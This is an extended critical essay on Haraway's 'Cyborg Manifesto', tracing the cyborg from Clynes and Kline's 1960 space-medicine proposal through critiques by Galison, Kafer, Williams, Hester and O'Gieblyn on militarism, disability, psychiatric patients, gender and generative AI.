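Haraway acknowledged the cyborg's military connections. She called modern war "a cyborg orgy", coded by C3I (command, control, communication and intelligence), the US military's name for the systems that direct its forces. She put C3I's cost at 84 billion dollars in the 1984 defence budget, and also used the term as shorthand for the general ambition to turn the world into code and control it. She gave feminist writers the job of "recoding communication and intelligence to subvert command and control", that is, using two of the four functions against the other two.

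In the essay, Haraway described the cyborg as the dreadful end point of a Western ideal of independence, "an ultimate self untied at last from all dependency, a man in space". This description fits the dream of space travel better than it fits the astronaut Clynes and Kline imagined in 1960, who would have depended on his implants and at times on other people.

In the manifesto's best-known passage on descent, Haraway calls cyborgs the "illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism, not to mention state socialism". She adds that such offspring "are often exceedingly unfaithful to their origins" and that their fathers are "inessential". She infers that although cyborgs came out of military and capitalist projects, they need not serve those projects, so feminists may put them to other purposes.

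This is sound as a claim about what is possible. Haraway herself was an example, since she credited her doctorate to the American science-education policy that followed Sputnik. She observed that this policy, intended to produce loyal technocrats, had also produced large numbers of dissidents.

The inference leaves open how likely such unfaithfulness is, and for which things. A student can change her mind and a movement can adopt a word, but a missile's guidance system can't change its own purpose. Anyone who wants to use it differently needs access, money and technical skill, and its owners control all three. The argument also doesn't justify the word "inessential", since a father may have no authority over a child and still have passed on a good deal. Haraway came close to admitting this elsewhere in the essay, where she described technologies as frozen moments of the social relations that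 produced them and as tools for enforcing meanings.

The fathers in the passage are whole systems, and the 1985 text never names Clynes or Kline, even in its long notes. In the interview, Haraway says she cannot remember where she first met the word "cyborg" and felt as if she had made it up. She had read Norbert Wiener but doubted that he was the source. She read the 1960 paper only long after finishing the essay, when a graduate student, Chris Gray, told her about it. She was therefore reappropriating a word already used in fiction, medicine and military talk, and did not set out to answer Clynes and Kline.

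### Haraway's later account of 1960

Haraway answered Clynes and Kline in "Cyborgs to Companion Species", the ninth chapter of *The Haraway Reader*. She recounts the coining of the word and the experiment with the rat, and reads the proposal as a birth story in which man makes himself through his inventions, without a mother, and space flight delivers him from the Earth, the body and the slow pace of evolution. This is a fair reading, since Clynes and Kline invited man to take part in his own biological evolution.

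"Plainly, not all cyborgs have agreed to abide by this birth contract," Haraway continues. The contract is the expectation that the cyborg will carry on the story of self-made man. She describes her manifesto as an attempt to write "another surrogacy agreement", under which the cyborg would help people live with technology without forgetting the machinery of war. In 1985 she had called the cyborg's fathers inessential. The contract metaphor gives its origins more weight, because a contract binds until someone renegotiates it.

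Some of Haraway's history is inaccurate. She describes the 1960 cyborgs as NASA hybrids, although the paper came out of an Air Force symposium and NASA's study followed. She also writes that feedback-controlled circuits joined the rat to its pump, but the pump worked without feedback.

Haraway's boldest claim is that joining the pump to the animal produced an "enhanced command-control-communication-intelligence system (C3I)". Clynes and Kline did not use that term. Their blood-pressure loop certainly involves control, and it also involves communication if the word covers a signal from a sensor to a pump. Command appears mainly in the emergency plan that let someone on Earth trigger the astronaut's medication. Military intelligence, meaning information about an enemy, has no counterpart. The 1960 devices also regulated one body to keep it alive, whereas a C3I system coordinates many separate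 forces for battle.

The comparison works better as a claim about a shared way of thinking than as a literal claim about the rat, which was neither a weapon nor a command post. Officers planning a battle and engineers designing an implant could both picture their task as moving information through a system to control it. That resemblance interested Haraway, and the 1960 paper supports it.

### Why she turned to dogs

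By the end of the 1990s Haraway thought the cyborg was losing its critical force. She said in the interview that it had "a rather short half-life" as an oppositional figure. By "figure" she meant an image, both material and imaginary, that ties people to particular histories. The internet had drawn everyone into networks so literally that calling people cyborgs could now be banal or even comforting. She kept the cyborg as a junior member of a larger family she called companion species. Its main representatives were dogs, two of which she was training for agility competitions.

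Dogs suited Haraway because, in her account, they and humans had shaped each other, whereas the story of the self-made astronaut begins with man as the inventor. She drew on the geneticist Robert Wayne and his colleagues, who compared DNA from 162 wolves and 140 dogs and concluded that dogs had separated from wolves more than 100,000 years ago. She combined this with a proposal by Susan Crockford, an expert on ancient animal remains, that the calmest wolves began to domesticate themselves by feeding on waste around human settlements. People then took over some of the work of raising the pups.

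The science was less settled than Haraway's use of it might suggest. Other researchers disputed Wayne's dates, and Crockford disagreed with him about who had started domestication. Haraway acknowledged the dispute and said she was combining her favourite parts of the two accounts. The history of dogs has not been peaceful, since armies have used them in war and breeders have closely controlled their reproduction.

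Haraway's turn from cyborgs to dogs also reversed one of her earlier arguments. In 1985 she had valued the cyborg because it had no origin story in the Western sense. In her work on dogs, she looked for an origin story that people could live with, and she wrote that telling it required "muting" the cyborg's language of command and control. The table below compares the 1960 cyborg with the one Haraway proposed in 1985.

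| | The 1960 cyborg | Haraway's cyborg |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To keep a person alive in space without constant attention to equipment | To help feminists form alliances and contest the uses of technology |
| Boundary | Joins a body to devices but keeps the human purpose separate | Blurs human and animal, organism and machine, physical and non-physical |
| Control | Automatic feedback, with outside intervention in psychosis | Shared responsibility for machines, in opposition to C3I |
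| Gender | Male by assumption | "Post-gender" in 1985, female in Haraway's later account |
| Origin | Physiology, cybernetics and space medicine | Militarism, capitalism and state socialism, whose purposes it may betray |

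## What scholars say Haraway's cyborg keeps from its origins

Haraway responded to the cyborg's military origins by arguing that illegitimate offspring can be unfaithful to their parents. Several scholars have tried to identify what her cyborg may still have inherited. Haraway had not read Clynes and Kline when she wrote the manifesto, so these scholars have to explain how anything passed from the 1960 paper to her 1985 text. She had read Norbert Wiener, and Peter Galison's claim of inheritance concerns Wiener's cybernetics.

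### The enemy in the theory

In his interview with Najafi, Galison says that cybernetics let Haraway describe the world without opposing male technology to female nature. He does not want that opposition back, but he warns that anyone who adopts cybernetics takes on a military way of organising things and a concept of the enemy, along with the blurred line between human and non-human.

Galison's evidence is the history of Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor. He contrasts the enemy Wiener imagined with two others from the same war: the Japanese, whom many Americans and British saw as subhuman, and the anonymous inhabitants of a city far below a bomber. Wiener's enemy was a rational opponent whom nobody could see or speak to, but whose moves a machine might calculate. Galison thinks this experience deeply influenced the technology.

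He also thinks people come to see themselves the way they pictured their enemies. After the war, American experts who had studied the bombing of German industry walked through the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and began to ask what such a bomb would do to Pittsburgh. Planners then mapped American cities as targets and looked for ways to spread out their housing and factories.

Galison thinks a borrower who takes one element of a movement cannot ignore its context, but he does not think that element brings the whole movement with it. He says the Nazis developed life jackets in concentration camps, yet nobody who wears a life jacket invokes the Nazi system of annihilation. He also mentions the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who used feedback to study society and "is not trying to kill people with torpedoes".

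Galison does not explain why cybernetics keeps more of its past than a life jacket does. One difference is that a life jacket works whatever its wearer thinks about human beings, while anyone who uses cybernetics has to describe human beings in its terms. Wiener left out the pilot's reasons because he could not ask for them. A theorist who leaves out the reasons of people who are free to answer keeps that wartime habit without Wiener's excuse. By this test, how much of the wartime past someone inherits depends on what they borrow. Clynes and Kline's blood-pressure loop, for example, used feedback but involved no enemy.

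Haraway's case is more mixed. Csicsery-Ronay (1998), in *The Cyborg and the Kitchen Sink*, reads her cyborg as a creature of networks, free to make any alliance its survival requires, and doubts that she can explain why it would do good rather than harm. His doubt is close to Galison's worry, since a military planner could accept the same description of the cyborg. But Csicsery-Ronay also observes that classic systems theory had no need for human will, and that Haraway reversed this. Her version restores the human will that Wiener's black box left out, because people who understand the world as a communication system can intervene in it and show how far it had depended on hidden human decisions.

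Galison's warning applies to Haraway's language of codes to crack and commands to subvert, because that language still implies an opponent. It applies much less to her account of alliances, which she could have developed without cybernetics.

Csicsery-Ronay argues that Haraway's cyborg also inherits from the stories of lost wholeness that she rejected. She wrote that everyone has been injured and needs regeneration, and he asks how people who were never whole could be injured. He adds that the salamander, her example of regeneration, can regulate its own wholeness, which would make it resemble the self-regulating cyborg of 1960. Haraway could fairly reply that an injury requires only that something worked before, not that it was perfect, and that the salamander's new leg may grow back misshapen.

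### Disabled people as ready-made cyborgs

Alison Kafer also objects to describing people without asking them. In "The Cyborg and the Crip", a chapter of her 2013 book, she examines a sentence in which Haraway suggests that "paraplegics and other severely handicapped people" may have the most intense experiences of joining with machines. ("Crip", from "cripple", is a word that some disabled activists and scholars have reclaimed.) Haraway's only example is fictional, a severely disabled child in Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang* who survives because her brain is placed in a spaceship.

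Kafer notices that Haraway used the newer word "disabled" in a footnote to the same sentence. She suspects that Haraway chose "severely handicapped" for the main text to make readers picture a body wholly dependent on technology, but makes clear that this is a guess. She argues more firmly that Haraway uses disabled people only as an illustration and leaves them out of her discussion of political action.

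Other critics had raised a similar objection about race and class. Haraway had also used the word "cyborg" for Asian women who assembled computer chips. She later agreed that this was a kind of imperialism and said she would be more cautious about applying it to others. According to Kafer, none of these critics questioned the link between cyborgs and disabled people.

Kafer argues that in practice people don't apply the word "cyborg" to everyone, as Haraway did. Her best evidence is the press coverage of Oscar Pistorius, a sprinter with prosthetic legs who tried to qualify for the 2008 Olympics. Reporters called him a cyborg but did not use the word for athletes accused of doping. The label therefore separated disabled bodies from supposedly natural ones, which was the kind of division Haraway wanted to undo. Yet a drug that acts inside the body without the runner's attention is closer to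 Clynes and Kline's 1960 idea of a cyborg than a running blade is.

Calling someone a cyborg can also hide who pays for a device and where it came from. Kafer quotes the anthropologist Steven Kurzman, who writes that if he is a cyborg, it is because his artificial leg cost $11,000, because he had to find a job with health insurance to get it, and because its design draws on the military technology that has blown off other young men's limbs. He says the leg alone does not make him one.

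Kafer's own example is eLEGS, a powered frame that helps some paralysed people walk. Berkeley Bionics based it on a military frame for carrying heavy loads, which the company licensed to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. This military inheritance is more literal than the one Galison describes, but it may constrain the user less, because the frame, like the life jacket, works for someone who opposes war.

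### What is known about patients at Rockland

Kafer also wants people who use the cyborg as a concept to acknowledge Rockland, the hospital where Clynes and Kline worked. Their plan to medicate a psychotic astronaut by remote control reminds her that Rockland held many patients indefinitely and medicated them heavily. Williams (2019) goes further in *Heavenly Bodies*, claiming that Clynes and Kline's work was "very likely" based on testing and treating patients against their will.

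Kline's drug research on patients is well documented. Kafer says some Rockland patients "likely" took part in his trials, which is more cautious than necessary, since he ran his large reserpine study on the hospital's wards. She also quotes his description of reserpine's effects on people with schizophrenia. For the first two to three weeks, patients were frightened by a feeling that they could not control their impulses. Some screamed and threw themselves to the floor, and delusions and hallucinations increased. Kline apparently believed the patients improved later.

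His description shows that the treatment was hard on patients, but not whether they had agreed to it. Kafer questions the ethics of such trials without saying that Kline forced anyone to take part. Williams cites only Kafer's chapter when claiming that patients were "very likely" treated against their will, which is a stronger claim than the chapter supports. Williams adds that American researchers often tested institutionalised patients without consent, well into the 1970s. This makes it more likely that patients at Rockland had not consented, but doesn't prove it. Williams's claim also covers "instrumental interventions", but the trials Kafer describes involved only drugs.

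According to Kafer, critics repeatedly accused Rockland of contributing to patients' deaths through lethal doses or combinations of drugs. Its workers and affiliated group homes also faced accusations of rape and malnourishment. State investigators consistently rejected the charges, though Kafer finds it troubling that there were so many. Williams concedes that the worst abuses may not have happened under Clynes and Kline's direction but says that they "did happen on their watch". A state's investigation of its own hospital can be wrong, but Williams neither mentions the investigators' findings nor gives independent evidence against them.

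The reserpine in the astronaut's emergency pump is the clearest link between the wards and the cyborg. Kline probably drew on his hospital experience here, although neither Kafer nor Williams shows that anyone tested a pump or a control loop on a Rockland patient.

Haraway had not read the paper, so none of this could have influenced her through it. Kafer is arguing about how people should use the cyborg now. Haraway wrote of "pleasure in the confusion of boundaries", but a confined patient who cannot refuse a drug has lost control of the boundary of his own body. Haraway also asked people to take responsibility for how they draw boundaries, and Kafer wants that responsibility to include the history of institutions like Rockland.

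### Why the critics keep the figure

Kafer wants to keep the cyborg. She values Haraway's politics of affinity because it would let an amputee, a blind person and a former psychiatric patient campaign together without pretending that their experiences are the same. Discussions of the cyborg are also among the few places in critical theory where disabled people appear, and she would rather challenge how theorists portray them than leave the subject to others.

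The cyborg's divided loyalties also add to its appeal, because many disabled people depend on institutions they criticise. Laura Hershey appeared on posters for the Muscular Dystrophy Association as a child in 1973 and 1974, and later helped lead protests against the pity its fundraising telethon encouraged. She used a ventilator and a powered wheelchair, products of the same medical system that the charity supported. Kafer also discusses Bradley Lewis, who used Haraway's ideas to examine the antidepressant Prozac. Lewis used the cyborg to challenge the drug industry, the field in which Nathan Kline had made his name, and Kafer considers this a good example of the cyborg being unfaithful to its origins.

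Kafer proposes calling people like Hershey cyborgs because of their politics, not their equipment. This avoids automatically treating disabled people as examples of cyborgs, but it weakens the concept, since a campaigner who uses no special device could also qualify. Kafer argues only that the figure of the cyborg is useful. She admits that cyborg theory is not necessary and that these activists would probably not call themselves cyborgs.

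Hamraie (2015) reviews Kafer's book and three others in *Cripping Feminist Technoscience*, and calls Kafer's chapter the most accessible, concise and rigorous critique of Haraway's cyborg so far. Hamraie also shows that the habit Kafer criticised had continued. In *The Posthuman*, published the same year as Kafer's book, the philosopher Rosi Braidotti used Pistorius as evidence that humanity was merging with technology.

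Williams calls the manifesto "flawed but possibly still salvageable" and wants to keep Haraway's metaphor for people's entanglement with technology. Williams starts from a remark by Ashley Shew, a scholar of technology and disability, that everyone would be disabled in space. People who move by pushing off surfaces or using their arms might do better in weightlessness than people who rely on their legs. This fits Clynes and Kline's premise that a body suits a particular environment. But Williams also claims that the cyborg concept was invented to address the experiences of marginalised people, whereas Clynes and Kline were writing about healthy astronauts.

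### Who needs whom in space

If everyone is disabled in space, an astronaut makes a poor symbol of independence. Haraway used the man in space as an image of a self that needs nobody. Hester agrees that popular culture often presents him that way, but points out that Clynes and Kline stressed how exposed he was. He could survive only with elaborate equipment and the work of many experts on the ground.

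Hester traces the heroic image partly to NASA's choice of military jet pilots as its first astronauts. She cites research that found ideas about masculinity in the engineering too, since American designers did not want spacecraft so automatic that the pilot became a passenger. The astronaut's less heroic counterpart was the medical test subject, whom others monitored and dosed. Hester compares this with the contraceptive pill, which the United States approved in 1960. More than 200 women took part in a trial in Puerto Rico, where social workers collected samples from house to house. The women received little information about the pill's safety because almost none existed.

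The comparison shows why the cyborg fits the image of the male hero badly. The astronaut in the 1960 paper would have been fragile and dependent, traits that people have often treated as feminine or as signs of disability. The comparison does not link the pill trials to Clynes and Kline historically.

Haraway's reading can still hold in part despite this correction, because she was describing an ideal, not an astronaut's actual condition. Clynes and Kline accepted that the astronaut would depend on his devices, but the devices would have worked without his conscious attention, so he would not have noticed his dependence. Haraway wanted people to recognise their dependence on machines and on one another. The two cyborgs therefore have more in common in this respect than her image of the man in space suggests.

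Hester counts users of hormonal contraceptive implants as everyday cyborgs. The implants change how a body works without altering heredity or needing the user's attention. But such an implant would be only one component of the full cyborg that Clynes and Kline defined, as was the pump in their rat.

### Clynes's later view

Clynes did not think becoming a cyborg would change anyone's gender. In an interview with Chris Hables Gray in *The Cyborg Handbook* (1995), quoted by Hester, he insisted that a cyborg is "a he or a she" and never an "it". He said the alterations that make someone a cyborg affect their sexuality no more than riding a bicycle does, and leave their "essential identity" unchanged.

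By then Clynes had imagined much more radical cyborgs. According to *Cyborgs in the NYTimes*, a reposted newspaper column, Cyborg II would use mental exercises to alter the emotions. Cyborg III would have genetic changes to widen its emotional range, Cyborg IV would have deeper genetic changes, and Cyborg V would separate the mind from the body. He believed that the essence of being human would survive all these changes.

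His reasons are hard to reconcile with these proposals. In the passages Hester quotes, he argues that genes and chromosomes determine sex and that the brain's circuits express it. But Cyborgs III and IV would have altered genes, and Cyborg V would have left the body behind. If biology fixes a person's identity, changes this large should at least put that identity in doubt.

Nathan Kline saw fewer limits than Clynes. In a paper that grew out of a 1967 meeting, he speculated that by 2000 drugs might strengthen or end mothering behaviour and regulate sexual responses. He was closer to Haraway's view that gender could change, but he treated the change as a matter for pharmacology. Neither man shared Haraway's political hope for a world without gender.

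### Whether the image still disturbs

By 1998 Csicsery-Ronay thought the radical ideas of the mid-1980s, including the cyborg, had become familiar enough to seem banal. Kafer later acknowledged that some scholars found the figure stale from overuse. She quoted Haraway, who, when asked about the cyborg's popularity, wanted to keep "pushing" it instead of giving it up, though Haraway had by then turned much of her attention to dogs.

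Meghan O'Gieblyn, writing in The Yale Review in July 2026, argues that the cyborg has lost all its power to disrupt. Its mixture of metal and flesh was horrifying in the 1980s, but generative AI now produces text, voices and images that people often cannot tell from human work, so there is no visible boundary to cross. She thinks a wraith, a ghostly double of a living person, is a better monster for the present, because sexualised deepfakes can reproduce a woman's face and voice against her will. Feminists have responded by campaigning for laws that make boundaries clearer, whereas Haraway wanted to confuse them. O'Gieblyn concedes that Haraway gave few practical suggestions for turning technology to feminist ends, but she values the manifesto because it can still encourage a dispirited movement to imagine radical alternatives that do not simply continue the past. She contrasts this with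 machine learning, which she says recasts old stories. The contrast is too sharp, since Haraway also made her myth from existing science fiction, but O'Gieblyn's case for the manifesto does not depend on it.
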